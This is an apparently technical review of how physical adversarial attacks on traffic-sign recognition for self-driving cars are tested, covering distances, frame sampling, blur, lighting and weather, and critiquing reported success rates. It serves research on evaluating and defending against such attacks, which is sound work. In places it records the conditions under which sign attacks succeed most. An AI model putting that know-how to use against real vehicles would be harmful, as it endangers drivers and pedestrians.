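The formula also converts distances in tests on small prints to equivalent distances for full-size signs. *The Outline of Deception*, the paper that introduced TSEP-Attack, photographed its A4 prints from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres at 0° and 15° to either side. If the printed sign fills the sheet's 0.21-metre width, it looks as large from those distances as a 0.76-metre stop sign does from 1.8, 3.6 and 5.4 metres through the same camera. A car travelling at 50 km/h would go from the farthest of these equivalent distances to the nearest in about a quarter of a second.

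Lu and colleagues justified using A4 prints by arguing that 0.5 and 1.5 metres from a print were equivalent to a few metres from a real American stop sign, which is 18, 24 or 30 inches wide. This is fair for the 1.5-metre photographs, which are equivalent to 3.3 to 5.4 metres depending on the sign, but the equivalent of 0.5 metres is closer than a car camera normally gets.

The TSEP-Attack researchers found that success fell with distance, and suggested that the small prints and the resulting loss of image quality were partly responsible. The photos probably had enough pixels, since the phone took pictures 3,072 pixels wide and the networks received crops reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. Even from 1.5 metres, a print filling the sheet would be wider than 128 pixels unless the lens had a field of view of nearly 120°. Focus, the fine detail of the print or the cropping may have played a part.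 A car camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels would record a full-size stop sign at 128 pixels wide from about 6 metres, and from farther away the networks would have less detail than in this test.

### Cropping

In classifier tests, cropping can also weaken the effect of distance. Eykholt and colleagues cropped their images by hand to match the clean images they had used to design the attack, then reduced the crops to 32 by 32 pixels, the input size of both networks.

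Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected that this largely removes the effects the grid is supposed to test. After resizing, a sign photographed from 5 feet and one photographed from 40 feet are the same size. A sign that appears half as wide because of the angle becomes roughly square again. Detail is still lost with distance, but the loss may have been small. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels records a stop sign 62 pixels wide from 40 feet, almost twice the 32 pixels the networks used, and the width doesn't fall below 32 pixels until about 24 metres (79 feet).

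If this argument is right, I would expect cropped photographs from 5 and 10 feet to look almost identical, but in the head-on tests the graffiti stickers failed at 5 feet and succeeded at 10.

 The network's confidence was below 50% both times, so slight differences in framing, blur or light may have been enough to change its answer.

Lu and colleagues also pointed out that detectors place boxes less exactly than a person does. Benchmarks often count a box as correct if its overlap with the correct box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A box of the right size can therefore be off to one side by a third of its width and still pass. An attack on a real system has to work despite such shifts, which hand-cropping removes.

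When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the images more loosely and partly at random, the targeted success rate fell from 100% in the stationary test to 70% against their first network (LISA-CNN), and from 80% to 60% against the second (GTSRB-CNN). If the crops came from the same stationary photographs, looser framing reduced the success rate more than switching to the drive-by test, which lowered it by 15 percentage points for the first network and did not lower it for the second.

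Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors on the original photographs and videos, and both found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. Lu's team concluded that there was no evidence yet of a physical pattern that could fool a detector. Chen and colleagues have since provided such evidence, but the objection to hand-cropping still applies to any classifier test. A tester can address it by taking the crops from the detector that would supply them in practice, or by scoring many randomly shifted crops of each photograph.

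### How other grids compare

The table below compares several grids. The last column gives the sign's width in the image, in pixels, at the farthest position for a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so that full-size signs and small prints can be compared on one scale. The signs in the last two rows are assumed to be 0.6 metres wide.

| Test | Object | Positions | Width at the farthest position |
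|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Stop sign, 0.76 m | 5 to 40 feet, 0° to 60°, 15 positions | 62 pixels |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | Poster, 0.6 m | 5 to 25 m in 5 m bands, four angles | 24 pixels |
| *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack* | Poster, 0.6 m | 0 to 30 m in 5 m bands, several angles | 20 pixels |
| *The Outline of Deception* | A4 print, 0.21 m | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, 0° and ±15° | 140 pixels |
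| *Distilling Vision-Language Models* | Speed-limit sign | 0.76, 2.03, 2.92 and 4.58 m | 131 pixels |
| *The Spectrum Strikes Back* | Stop and speed-limit signs | 5 to 20 m | 30 pixels |

At the greatest distance tested, a sign can appear seven times as wide in one test as in another. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests distances only up to 4.58 metres. Its researchers put two printed bars on a real Speed Limit 35 sign to compare a defence with ordinary networks. Four ordinary networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the defended versions did so in 12 of 16. The 16 cases come from only four photographs, each taken at a different distance, so they provide much less independent evidence than 16 separate photographs would.

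A grid that ends so close to the sign can also miss the distances at which an attack works best. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) placed a display of infrared lights in front of real signs. On a 30 km/h sign, its success rate was low at 5 metres and higher from 10 to 20 metres. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle started 50 metres from a printed stop sign altered with Chen and colleagues' method and drove towards it. The attack fooled the vehicle's detector at 25 and 20 metres, well beyond the farthest position in the 15-position grid.

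### Choosing the positions

The following procedure uses a camera with a 1,000-pixel focal length and a 1,920-pixel-wide image, and a 0.76-metre stop sign 3 metres to the side.

1. Measure the focal length in pixels, and correct it for any resizing before recognition.

2. Find the near and far limits. The near limit is where the sign starts to leave the frame, here about 3.5 metres ahead. For the far limit, photograph the clean sign from farther and farther away until the system no longer reads it reliably. Suppose that this happens just beyond 28 metres. Stopping much earlier is risky, since Zhao and colleagues noted that a car which first recognises a stop sign at 10 metres may be too late to stop.

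3. Space the distances by pixel size. Positions at 5, 7, 10, 14, 20 and 28 metres give widths of about 152, 109, 76, 54, 38 and 27 pixels, each roughly 30% smaller than the one before. This spacing is good for finding where an attack stops working. An average meant to represent a drive needs different weights, because a car records different numbers of frames over these intervals.

4. Keep the camera parallel to the road, without turning it towards the sign. The viewing angle then follows from the offset and runs from 31° at 5 metres to 6° at 28 metres. Repeat the series with a larger offset if cars in another lane also have to obey the sign.

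5. Test bends and junctions separately, with the camera or the sign turned. Use the same angles at every distance, so that the results can separate the two effects. Camera height may deserve the same treatment if the system is also meant for lorries. A test on number plates, *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026), combined ten distances with seven camera heights, which makes 70 positions.

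6. Photograph both the clean and the altered sign several times at each position. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) used 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. Ten photographs of each sign at the six distances above come to 120. Move the camera away and set it up again between shots, because a burst from one tripod position repeats the same framing and light.

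7. Decide how to average the positions before photographing the altered sign, and publish the result for each position along with its distance, angle and pixel size.

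## Filming the sign from a moving vehicle

In a drive-by test, the car's speed and the camera's frame rate determine how many images show the sign from each distance, whereas in a grid the experimenter chooses the number. Most of the frames from a drive-by usually show the sign from far away.

### The original procedure

Eykholt and colleagues started recording about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign, drove towards it along a straight track at 0 to 20 mph, and stopped recording once the car passed it. They meant this to resemble driving up to a sign in a large city. They filmed the clean sign and each altered sign this way and kept every tenth frame.

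LISA-CNN, a network for American signs, gave a stop sign the target label in 100% of the sampled frames when a printed poster covered the sign, and in 84.8% when stickers were used instead. The stickers made for GTSRB-CNN produced the target label in 87.5% of frames.

They sampled the video because they expected a self-driving car to skip frames to save computing time. They called it an open question whether the interval affects the result, so they also tried every fifteenth frame and saw no significant change.

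That check is weaker than it sounds. The paper gives percentages without frame counts, but a rate of 84.8% requires at least 33 frames (28 successes out of 33). If the original sample had 33, taking every fifteenth frame of the video instead would give about 22, and each frame would change the rate by 4.5 percentage points. Half of those 22 would also be in the original sample if both samples started from the same frame.

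Sampling every ten frames or every fifteen should also give similar averages, because both intervals spread the sample evenly over the approach. If the phone recorded 30 frames a second, a car at 20 mph would travel 3 metres in ten frames and 4.5 metres in fifteen. The interval matters more for a short stretch of road, since the last 10 metres would supply only two or three frames.

Testers who sample every tenth frame can start from any of the first ten, and scoring all ten possible samples and reporting how much the results vary takes little extra computation. Scoring every frame also works, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres a second moves 33 cm between frames, which makes a sign 40 metres away appear less than 1% larger. Twelve frames from each of ten drives are therefore much better evidence than 120 frames from one drive.

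### How other teams drove

Lu and colleagues ran their detector on two frames a second. They noticed that the sign left the picture towards the end of the approach and thought the camera might never have got close enough to capture the altered pattern. Sampling every half second would also have given the detector few close views.

Sitawarin and colleagues' software processed one frame every 74 cm. Chen and colleagues recorded 24 frames a second and scored every frame, so their three drives produced 367, 405 and 445 frames. If each drive covered the full 200 feet, the average speeds were between about 7 and 9 mph, and this small difference in speed changed the number of frames by about a fifth.

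In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, the researchers projected an infrared pattern onto the sign and mounted the camera on the car's rear-view mirror. They started 30 metres away and drove past at 10 km/h and again at 30 km/h. Because it used two set speeds, this is one of the few tests that can provide any evidence about the effect of speed.

A common shortcut is to move the camera straight at the sign and rotate the sign to imitate a change of angle. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) objected to this in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* because real signs stand beside the road. They instead filmed a roadside stop sign along the direction of travel, in nine distance bands from 45 metres down to 4 metres, where the stop line drops out of the camera's view.

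*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* placed its false sign directly ahead of the car in some drives and off to the side in others. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* moved a camera towards prints on a white wall instead of filming from a car. The sign grows in the picture as it would during a drive, but this setup does not reproduce the vibration, the street background or the sideways movement of a roadside sign.

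| Test | Start and end | Speed | Frames scored | Sign placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 76 m until the car passed the sign | 0–32 km/h | Every 10th | Ahead, on a straight track |
| Lu and colleagues | Start not given; sign left the picture | Not given | 2 a second | Fixed over a real stop sign |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | About 25 m, towards the sign | About 16 km/h | Every 5th of 30 a second | Pole on the left of the road |
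| Chen and colleagues | About 61 m, towards the sign | 8–24 km/h | All, at 24 a second | Parking lot, beside a real sign |
| Wang and colleagues | 45 m to 4 m | Filmed band by band | At least 400 per band | Roadside |
| *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks* | 30 m, then past the sign | 10 and 30 km/h | All cropped frames | Outdoors, passed by the car |

### Why distant views dominate

For a car at constant speed, the number of frames is

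$$N = \frac{r \times D}{v}$$

where $r$ is the frame rate, $D$ the length of road filmed and $v$ the speed. If the aim is to learn how much a particular system sees, $r$ should be the rate at which its software processes images, which may be lower than the camera's. In *RACF* (2026), a study of a defence for camera-based braking, the images travelled to the computer at about 50 a second but each took 49 milliseconds to process, so the system handled about 20.

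The frames are spread evenly along the road, but not evenly over pixel sizes. By the pixel-size formula, a sign of real width $W$ appears $s$ pixels wide at a distance of $fW/s$, with $f$ the focal length in pixels. While the sign grows from $s$ to $s+1$ pixels, the car therefore covers

$$\frac{fW}{s} - \frac{fW}{s+1} = \frac{fW}{s(s+1)} \approx \frac{fW}{s^2}$$

Multiplying this distance by $r/v$ gives the number of frames the camera records at that size:

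$$n(s) \approx \frac{r f W}{v s^2}$$

Each time the sign doubles in width in the video, the camera records a quarter as many frames per pixel of growth. Wang and colleagues derived this relationship and found that sign sizes followed a similar curve in 30 simulated drives at 25 mph. They pointed out that earlier attack designers had treated all sizes as equally common.

For example, a car might approach a 0.76-metre stop sign at a steady 10 metres a second (36 km/h), carrying a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels that records 30 frames a second. If the tester keeps the frames from 45 metres to 5 metres, that gives 30 × 40 / 10 = 120 frames, in which the sign grows from 17 to 152 pixels wide. The camera records between five and six frames for each pixel of growth when the sign is about 20 pixels wide, but only about one frame for every three pixels of growth when it is about 80 pixels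 wide.

Half of the 120 frames come from beyond 25 metres, where the sign is at most 30 pixels wide. Only 15 come from the last 5 metres, although the sign doubles in width there, from 76 to 152 pixels.

This can make a hiding attack look much stronger than it is. Wang and colleagues reproduced a version of Eykholt and colleagues' attack designed for YOLO v2, an early version of the YOLO detector, and measured how often the detector found the clean and altered signs in each band. Subtracting those rates from 100% gives the share of frames in which it missed them:

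| Distance | Clean sign missed | Altered sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 42% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10% |
| 10–15 m | 29% | 24% |
| 15–20 m | 69% | 65% |
| 20–45 m | 100% | Almost 100% |

At constant speed, the number of frames from each band is proportional to the band's length. The detector would then miss the altered sign in about 74% of the frames between 45 and 4 metres, but it would also miss the clean sign in about 73%. Within 10 metres, where the detector always found the clean sign, it would miss the altered one in only 15% of frames. The paper's overall success rate for this attack, 71.2%, is an unweighted average of the miss rates in the nine bands, so it includes distances at which the detector couldn't detect any stop sign, altered or clean.

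### When the car brakes

A driver normally slows down when approaching a stop sign, so the camera records more frames per metre. Suppose the car in the example travels at 10 metres a second until it is 25 metres from the sign, then brakes at 2.5 m/s². It stops after $10^2/(2 \times 2.5) = 20$ metres, which leaves it 5 metres from the sign. The car takes 4 seconds to stop and covers the last 5 metres of that distance in 2 seconds.

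| Distance to the sign | Frames at a steady 10 m/s | Frames with braking |
|---|---|---|
| 45–25 m | 60 | 60 |
| 25–10 m | 45 | 60 |
| 10–5 m | 15 | 60 |
| Total | 120 | 180 |

An attack that works only within 10 metres succeeds in 15 of 120 frames (12.5%) in the steady drive and 60 of 180 (33%) in the braking one. If the camera keeps running for 5 seconds after the car has stopped, it adds 150 more successful frames, and the success rate rises to 64%. For an attack that works only beyond 25 metres, braking lowers the rate from 50% to 33%. The stickers and the recognition software are the same in every case.

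Eykholt and colleagues did not drive at a steady speed, so the slower parts of the road counted for more in the 84.8% rate. Without the speed at each point, a reader can't tell whether this raised or lowered the rate.

Testers can remove the effect by calculating a success rate for each metre of road and then averaging the rates. The attack that works only within 10 metres then scores 5 out of 40 metres, or 12.5%, in both drives. This gives each metre the same weight as a drive at constant speed would, which is probably fair for a hiding attack, because a car that never detects the sign would not brake for it. A human driver who stops at the line during such a test records many more close views of the sign than a fooled car would.

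Even when the car's speed is constant, the choice of speed matters because a faster car captures fewer frames of the sign. *AdROD* (2026), which tests a defence for object detectors in a simulator, ran its perception software 20 times a second. At higher speeds, fewer frames contained the stop sign, and the defence had more trouble tracking the sign well enough to recognise an attack. The success rate per frame could still be the same at all these speeds.

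### Blur, shutter, exposure and compression

Speed can also change the individual frames. As the car approaches, a roadside sign moves outwards in the picture, and if it moves noticeably while the shutter is open, it blurs. With the sign at a sideways offset $o$, its distance from the centre of the picture is $fo/d$, so it moves at $fov/d^2$ pixels a second. For the same camera and speed, and an offset of 3 metres:

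| Distance | Width of the sign | Blur at 1/500 s | Blur at 1/30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 19 pixels | 0.04 pixels | 0.6 pixels |
| 10 m | 76 pixels | 0.6 pixels | 10 pixels |
| 5 m | 152 pixels | 2.4 pixels | 40 pixels |

Forward motion at this speed hardly blurs the sign in bright daylight, when exposures are short. In poor light, it could blur away fine detail when the sign is within about 10 metres of the camera. Vibration, by contrast, shifts the whole picture by the same number of pixels, so it affects small, distant signs most. A camera tilting at 10 degrees a second would smear the image by about 6 pixels in 1/30 of a second, which is nearly a third of the width of a stop sign 40 metres away.

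Most small cameras have a *rolling shutter*, which records the picture line by line instead of all at once. An object that moves sideways during the recording comes out slanted. The slant is usually negligible for a printed sign. A camera that takes 20 milliseconds to read 1,080 lines reads the 76 lines covering a stop sign at 10 metres in 1.4 milliseconds, and the sign moves less than half a pixel in that time.

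A rolling shutter can turn a flickering light into stripes across the picture. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses this effect in GhostStripe, an attack that shines rapidly flickering LEDs on a sign. People see steady light, while the camera records coloured bands. In the laboratory, the targeted version worked at all tested distances with exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter. At 1/500 it worked only within the equivalent of 17.5 metres, and at 1/250 it always failed. The paper argues that cars need exposures below 1/500 of a second to avoid motion blur. That is reasonable by day, but test results for this kind of attack mean little without the camera's exposure time and shutter type.

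Automatic exposure adds variation between drives. When the car comes out of the shade, or a patch of bright sky enters the picture, the camera adjusts over several frames and the sign becomes lighter or darker. If this happens during the altered-sign drive but not the clean one, the comparison is unfair. Locking the exposure prevents this, but a camera in a real car adjusts itself. It makes sense to do some drives with the exposure locked, to isolate the effect of the attack, and others with it on automatic, recording the setting for each frame.

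Video compression can remove much of the pattern on a sign only 20 pixels wide, because phones and dashcams save space by storing mainly the changes between frames and discarding fine detail. Driving software usually receives its images before this kind of compression, so even a recording from the car's own cameras, such as the Tesla dashcam videos used in *The Fluorescent Veil*, may differ from what the software receives.

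Testers can avoid recording video by running the detector live in the car. Lu and colleagues did this, and *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* did it with a processor on board its test vehicle. Testers who have to record can photograph the sign while stationary, compress the photographs with the same settings as the video, and compare the detector's scores before and after compression.

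### Measured effects of speed

Three of the tests compared speeds, with conflicting results. *The Fluorescent Veil* found a clear decline in success at higher speed. Its appearing attack fell from a 98% success rate with the car standing still to 83% at 15 km/h against YOLO v3, and from 91% to 77% against Faster R-CNN. The drop for its misreading attack ranged from 3 percentage points against a network the paper calls CNN to 17 points against GoogleNet.

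The paper attributes the decline to rapid changes in the sign's angle and to reflections from the ink. The reflections are plausible, but the models processed each frame separately, so how fast the angle changes should not affect their results. Blur may be a better explanation. The ink glows most visibly in dim surroundings, and the team ran its distance test at about 200 lux, roughly the light in a corridor. If the speed test used similar light, the camera probably needed long exposures, which blur footage shot from a moving vehicle.

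*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* compared speeds of about 10, 20 and 30 km/h and found no noticeable relationship with success. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* had mixed results:

| Goal of the attack | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Speed sign read as the lowest limit | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed sign read as the highest limit | 93.7% | 90.0% |
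| Stop sign read as a speed sign | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any sign read as any other | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign hidden from the detector | 79.8% | 85.7% |

Four of the rates fell and one rose. The researchers attributed the fluctuations to slight differences in the car's path and to the several hours the experiments took. In one 163-frame video, the attack failed in a single frame, which they attributed to motion blur. Because the results are so uneven, something other than speed could have caused even the 12-point drop for the stop sign.

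All three attacks depend on added light, so the tests are weak evidence of how speed affects stickers or posters. None of the tests went above 30 km/h, which is below the 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h) that Wang and colleagues give as the usual range on American roads with stop signs. The infrared study kept its speeds low for safety reasons.

### Recording the distance of each frame

A roadside sign leaves a forward-facing camera's view several metres before the car passes it, so recording until the car has passed adds frames with no sign in them. In a hiding test, each of those frames would count as a success for the attack. This matters most when the car stops, because the camera may keep recording after the sign has left its view. In the braking example, a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels would lose sight of the sign at about 6 metres, so no frame recorded while the car stood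 at 5 metres would show it. The last usable frame is the last one that shows the whole sign. Testers should find that frame by eye or by calculation, not from the detector's output, because the attack may have made the detector miss a sign that is still in view.

To sort the other frames by distance, testers can measure the sign's width in each one and solve the pixel-size formula for distance. The estimate becomes less accurate as the sign gets farther away. For the camera in the example, an error of one pixel changes it by about 3 cm at 5 metres but by 2.5 metres at 45 metres. Marks on the road every 5 metres, or wheel-speed readings matched to the video, work better at long range. However, if the vehicle is moving at 10 metres a second, a clock error of a tenth of a second between the wheel-speed readings and the video shifts every distance by a metre.

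The system in *RACF* logged, for each frame, whether it had detected the stop sign, the detection confidence, the estimated distance, the brake command and the time. Testers can use this log as a model and add the car's speed, the exposure time and the sign's pixel size.

With the log, testers can plot results against distance. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes* divided its road into 22 one-metre segments. When the camera first picked up the sign, the classifier misread it in 77.6% of frames but gave the most common wrong label in only 46.7%. Within 25 metres, those rates stayed above 97% and 80% respectively. Segments this short suit slow driving, since a camera recording 30 frames a second gets about 11 frames per metre at 10 km/h but only 3 at 36 km/h. At the higher speed, 5-metre segments or several drives give more reliable results.

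A plot can also show a brief failure that an average would hide. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a test car approached a stop sign at 10 mph, and a person partly blocked the camera's view of it at 9 metres. The system's confidence in the sign rose back above the detection threshold at about 7 metres, when the car needed 6 metres to stop.

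## Covering light, weather and time of day

Lighting can determine whether an attack works. In one indoor experiment, a projected pattern hid a stop sign from a detector in every frame in dim light, but in only 18% of frames when the sign received five times as much light. An attack's success rate and the clean sign's score therefore apply to the light in which the team measured them.

### Lux, contrast and exposure

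*Illuminance*, measured in *lux*, is the amount of light falling on a surface. One lux is one lumen (the unit of a lamp's light output) per square metre, so a projector that spreads 2,000 lumens over one square metre adds 2,000 lux.

| Setting | Approximate illuminance |
|---|---|
| Unlit road under a full moon | Under 1 lux |
| Sunrise or sunset, overcast | 40 lux |
| Road tunnel | 54 lux |
| Sunrise or sunset, clear sky | 400 lux |
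| Office | 500 lux |
| Sunny day | 18,000 lux |
| Surface squarely facing the midday sun | 100,000 lux |

The values for sunrise and sunset, the office and the sunny day come from *SLAP* by Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021), which tested projected patterns. The tunnel value comes from *Trapped by Their Own Light* by Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), which tested reflective patches. The rows for a sunny day and direct sun differ so much because illuminance depends on which way the surface faces. A sign facing away from the sun receives far less light than the road beneath it, so testers should place the meter on the face of the sign.

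The camera records the light that the sign sends back. For a matt surface, the brightness (*luminance*, in candelas per square metre) is

$$L = \frac{\rho E}{\pi}$$

where $E$ is the illuminance in lux and $\rho$ the share of light that the surface reflects. Suppose the white parts of a printed sign reflect 80% and the red parts 10%. At 7,000 lux their luminances are about 1,800 and 220, and at 80 lux about 20 and 2.5. The white is eight times as bright as the red in both cases, so dim light alone doesn't remove a printed pattern.

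Glare can reduce the contrast between the white and red parts of a sign. If sunlight reflected off a glossy surface adds 1,000 candelas per square metre to the whole sign at 7,000 lux, the white is only 2.3 times as bright as the red. Haze or a dirty windscreen in low sun has a similar effect.

Cameras on automatic exposure expose each frame for longer in dim light. Lovisotto and colleagues used a webcam on this setting, and its exposure time rose from 9 milliseconds at 600 lux to 33 milliseconds at 120 lux. At 30 frames a second, 33 milliseconds is the longest possible exposure, so in dimmer light the camera has to amplify the signal, which also amplifies the noise. Lovisotto and colleagues saw pixels change between consecutive frames of a motionless scene, and took the median of ten frames to remove this noise when measuring colours. A night drive can therefore add blur and noise that would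 be absent in daylight, and both can affect the clean sign as well.

### Headlights and reflective sheeting

Road signs usually have *retroreflective* sheeting, in which tiny glass beads or prisms send light back towards its source. In headlights, such a sign can look hundreds of times as bright to the driver as plain white paper. A poster or paper sticker that matches the sign by day may look dark beside it at night, so a night test on a paper print is a poor guide to how an attack would work on real sheeting.

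Tsuruoka and colleagues used the effect as an attack. They put retroreflective patches on signs, matching the signs' colours so that the patches blended in by day and lit up in headlights. They photographed the signs every five minutes as evening fell, in clear weather, and ran a version of the YOLO detector on the images. They counted the attack as successful on a photograph if the detector missed or misread the sign.

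The stop-sign attack succeeded 41.5% of the time at 1,170 lux, 85.9% at 900 lux and 100% at 530 lux. The attack on a speed-limit sign worked more than 90% of the time even at 4,000 lux. The light on the stop sign fell from 900 to 530 lux between about 20 and 10 minutes before sunset. A team that films the clean sign at the start of that interval and the altered sign at the end is comparing them in different light.

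The camera's position relative to the headlights also matters, because the sheeting returns most of the light in a narrow cone. Raising the camera by 25 cm, about 1° as seen from a sign 15 metres away, reduced the stop-sign attack's success rate against a classifier to 45%. Raising it by 50 cm, or moving it 25 cm to the left, reduced the rate to zero. Against the detector, the attack still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time with the camera in the same positions. A tester who holds a lamp beside the camera may therefore get different results from one who uses a car's own headlights and a camera behind the windscreen.

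This geometry changes as a car approaches the sign. In drives at 25 km/h, the classifier failed on the stop sign in 87% to 96% of frames in each distance band beyond 25 metres, but in only 28% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. Tsuruoka and colleagues found that the attack was also weaker at close range in their stationary test, which they attributed to steep angles reducing the light that reached the patch. The growing angle between headlight, sign and camera probably contributes too.

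### A false sign by day and by night

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, published in November 2025, compares the same attack in daylight and at night. Its researchers printed DiffSign patterns on posters 60 cm square and filmed them outdoors, at several angles and from 30 metres away to right in front of the camera. One poster imitated a stop sign and the other a 5 km/h speed-limit sign. The success rates are shares of all frames:

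| False sign | Sunny, about 18,000 lux | Cloudy, about 7,000 lux | Night, about 80 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| Speed limit, 5 km/h | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The paper's headline rate of 83.3% pools all these conditions and is close to the simple average of the six cells, 83.5%. It is too high for the false stop sign, which averages 69%, and too low for the speed-limit sign, which averages 98%. It also depends on how many of the tests took place at night, because the four daytime cells average 89% and the two night cells average 72%.

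The researchers suggested that the false stop sign did worse at night, particularly from far away, because it was hard to see. That may be part of the reason, but the speed-limit poster was the same size and its performance hardly dropped. The two posters had different patterns, and each was processed by a differently trained version of YOLO v5, so we can't tell from the results which difference mattered. A real stop sign at the same spot would have been a useful control.

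The stop sign's drop of almost 11 percentage points from sunny to cloudy weather is harder to explain by brightness. A camera has ample light at 7,000 lux, and the speed-limit sign did slightly better at that level than in the sun. Shadows, colour or ordinary variation between sessions could account for the drop. Repeating both sessions on other days would help to distinguish between these explanations.

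Angle also reduced the stop sign's rate, which averaged 92% head-on in sunny weather, compared with 85.4% over all the angles. The test against six further detectors used only head-on views in sunny weather, so it measures how the attack transfers between detectors only in favourable conditions.

Light levels vary widely at night. The poster was lit at 80 lux, twice the level the table above gives for an overcast sunset and far more than a sign on an unlit road gets before a car's headlights reach it. The setup description doesn't mention headlights. The 47.8% figure is therefore weak evidence about country roads, where a paper poster might be almost invisible until the car is close.

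The DiffSign paper claims that the attack can be 100% effective against a complete sign-recognition system, even at night. The researchers inferred this from spatial memorisation, a design in which a car remembers a detected sign until it has passed it. They did not test this in a car at night, and their runs in commercially available cars took place on a sunny afternoon.

### When daylight drowns the attack

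Ambient light affects a projected pattern more directly than a printed one, because the projector adds a fixed amount of light and the pattern loses contrast as daylight increases. Lovisotto and colleagues placed an office projector 2 metres from a real stop sign, where it added about 800 lux of white light. At 120 lux of ambient light, a fully lit patch of the sign receives 7.7 times as much light as an unlit one. The ratio falls to 2.3 at 600 lux, and would be 1.1 at the 7,000 lux of DiffSign's cloudy day.

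They measured the effect indoors, from 1 to 12 metres away and at angles up to 30° to either side. A success was a frame in which the network didn't report a stop sign:

| Network | 120 lux | 300 lux | 600 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3 (detector) | 100% | 96.5% | 17.8% |
| Mask R-CNN (detector) | 97.1% | 14.0% | 0.4% |
| GTSRB-CNN (classifier) | 99.9% | 48.0% | 7.2% |
| LISA-CNN (classifier) | 100% | 100% | 57.5% |

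The researchers designed a new pattern for each light level, so a mismatch between pattern and light doesn't explain the decline. The exact percentages are less certain, because the paper reports 69% for LISA-CNN at 600 lux in its comparison of defences but 57.5% in its comparison of light levels. The decline is far larger than that discrepancy for every network except LISA-CNN, where it is still clear.

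The thresholds also differ between detectors. At 300 lux, the attack works almost perfectly on YOLO v3 but rarely on Mask R-CNN. A team that tested only at 300 lux could therefore report a serious threat or a minor one, depending on the detector it used.

For the road test, the researchers mounted the sign 2 metres high on a private road, with the projector again about 2 metres in front of it. They drove towards it shortly before sunset in early October, at 10 to 15 km/h with the headlights on. The light at the sign was about 120 lux, and they reused the patterns designed indoors for that light level. They scored the approach from 18 metres to about 7 metres, where the sign left the camera's view. The attack succeeded in 100% of frames against the two classifiers and in over 77% against the two detectors.

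These results show that the projection can work from a moving viewpoint, but the light was chosen to suit it. The team concluded that the attack would work by day only when ambient light was below about 400 lux, for example under dark cloud or close to sunrise or sunset. They also concluded that ordinary headlights had a negligible effect. The headlights were on during the test, so the attack can work despite them, but measuring how much they weaken it would take a second run with them off. The team expected high beams to weaken the attack but did not test them.

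The choice of camera may also have changed the road results. The phone recorded 240 frames a second, which limits each exposure to about 4 milliseconds. The webcam had automatically set its exposure to 33 milliseconds in the same light. The road video therefore probably had less motion blur and more noise than video from a car camera running at 30 frames a second.

Lovisotto and colleagues reported results for the clean sign at 180 lux, where the networks mostly detected it, although LISA-CNN missed it in some frames. Testing the clean sign at each of the other light levels, and on the road, would show whether any of the misses at 120 lux came from the darkness rather than the attack.

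### Rain, fog, dirt and low sun

Tests of attacks that use light often report brightness because the attack depends on it. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* gives success rates at several brightness levels, including 2,000 lux, and the headline 98.31% success rate in *The Fluorescent Veil* is for low light. Searches that included work from 2025 and 2026 found no tests of altered or imitation traffic signs in real rain, fog or falling snow. Such tests may exist, but there appears to be no measured success rate for any of these conditions.

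The closest measured result for rain uses simulated rain and a different task. *CHAI* (2025) tests whether misleading text placed in a scene can hijack AI agents that interpret images, such as one that picks a landing place. With a rain filter over the images, the attack still succeeded in 62.5% to about 80% of cases, depending on the task and the model. The filter changes pixels in a finished picture and does not reproduce a wet sign, drops on a windscreen or scattered headlight beams, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on signs on a rainy road.

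Tsuruoka and colleagues extended their dusk results to rain and tunnels by comparing light levels. They put overcast or rainy weather at about 100 lux, well below the level at which their patches began to work at dusk. But the DiffSign test recorded about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day, and the stop-sign patches might not work at all in that much light. Even in rain as dark as 100 lux, water on the sheeting could change how the patches reflect. The inference is more plausible for a dry tunnel.

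Fog is easier to reason about, because it reduces contrast in a predictable way. If a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength over a distance $V$ (a common definition of visibility), the difference in brightness between the light and dark parts of a sign at distance $d$ falls to

$$0.05^{\,d/V}$$

of its original value. With visibility of 100 metres, 41% of the difference remains at 30 metres and 74% at 10 metres. The clean sign loses contrast in the same proportion.

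Researchers have studied dirt and damage mainly as ways to attack signs. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) uses tree leaves stuck to a sign, varying their species, size and rotation, while *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) imitates natural damage to the sign's surface. Both report that their patterns mislead recognition software. These results are a good reason to test the software on a dirty sign without stickers before attributing errors to the stickers, but they don't show whether a sticker attack still works when the sign is dirty.

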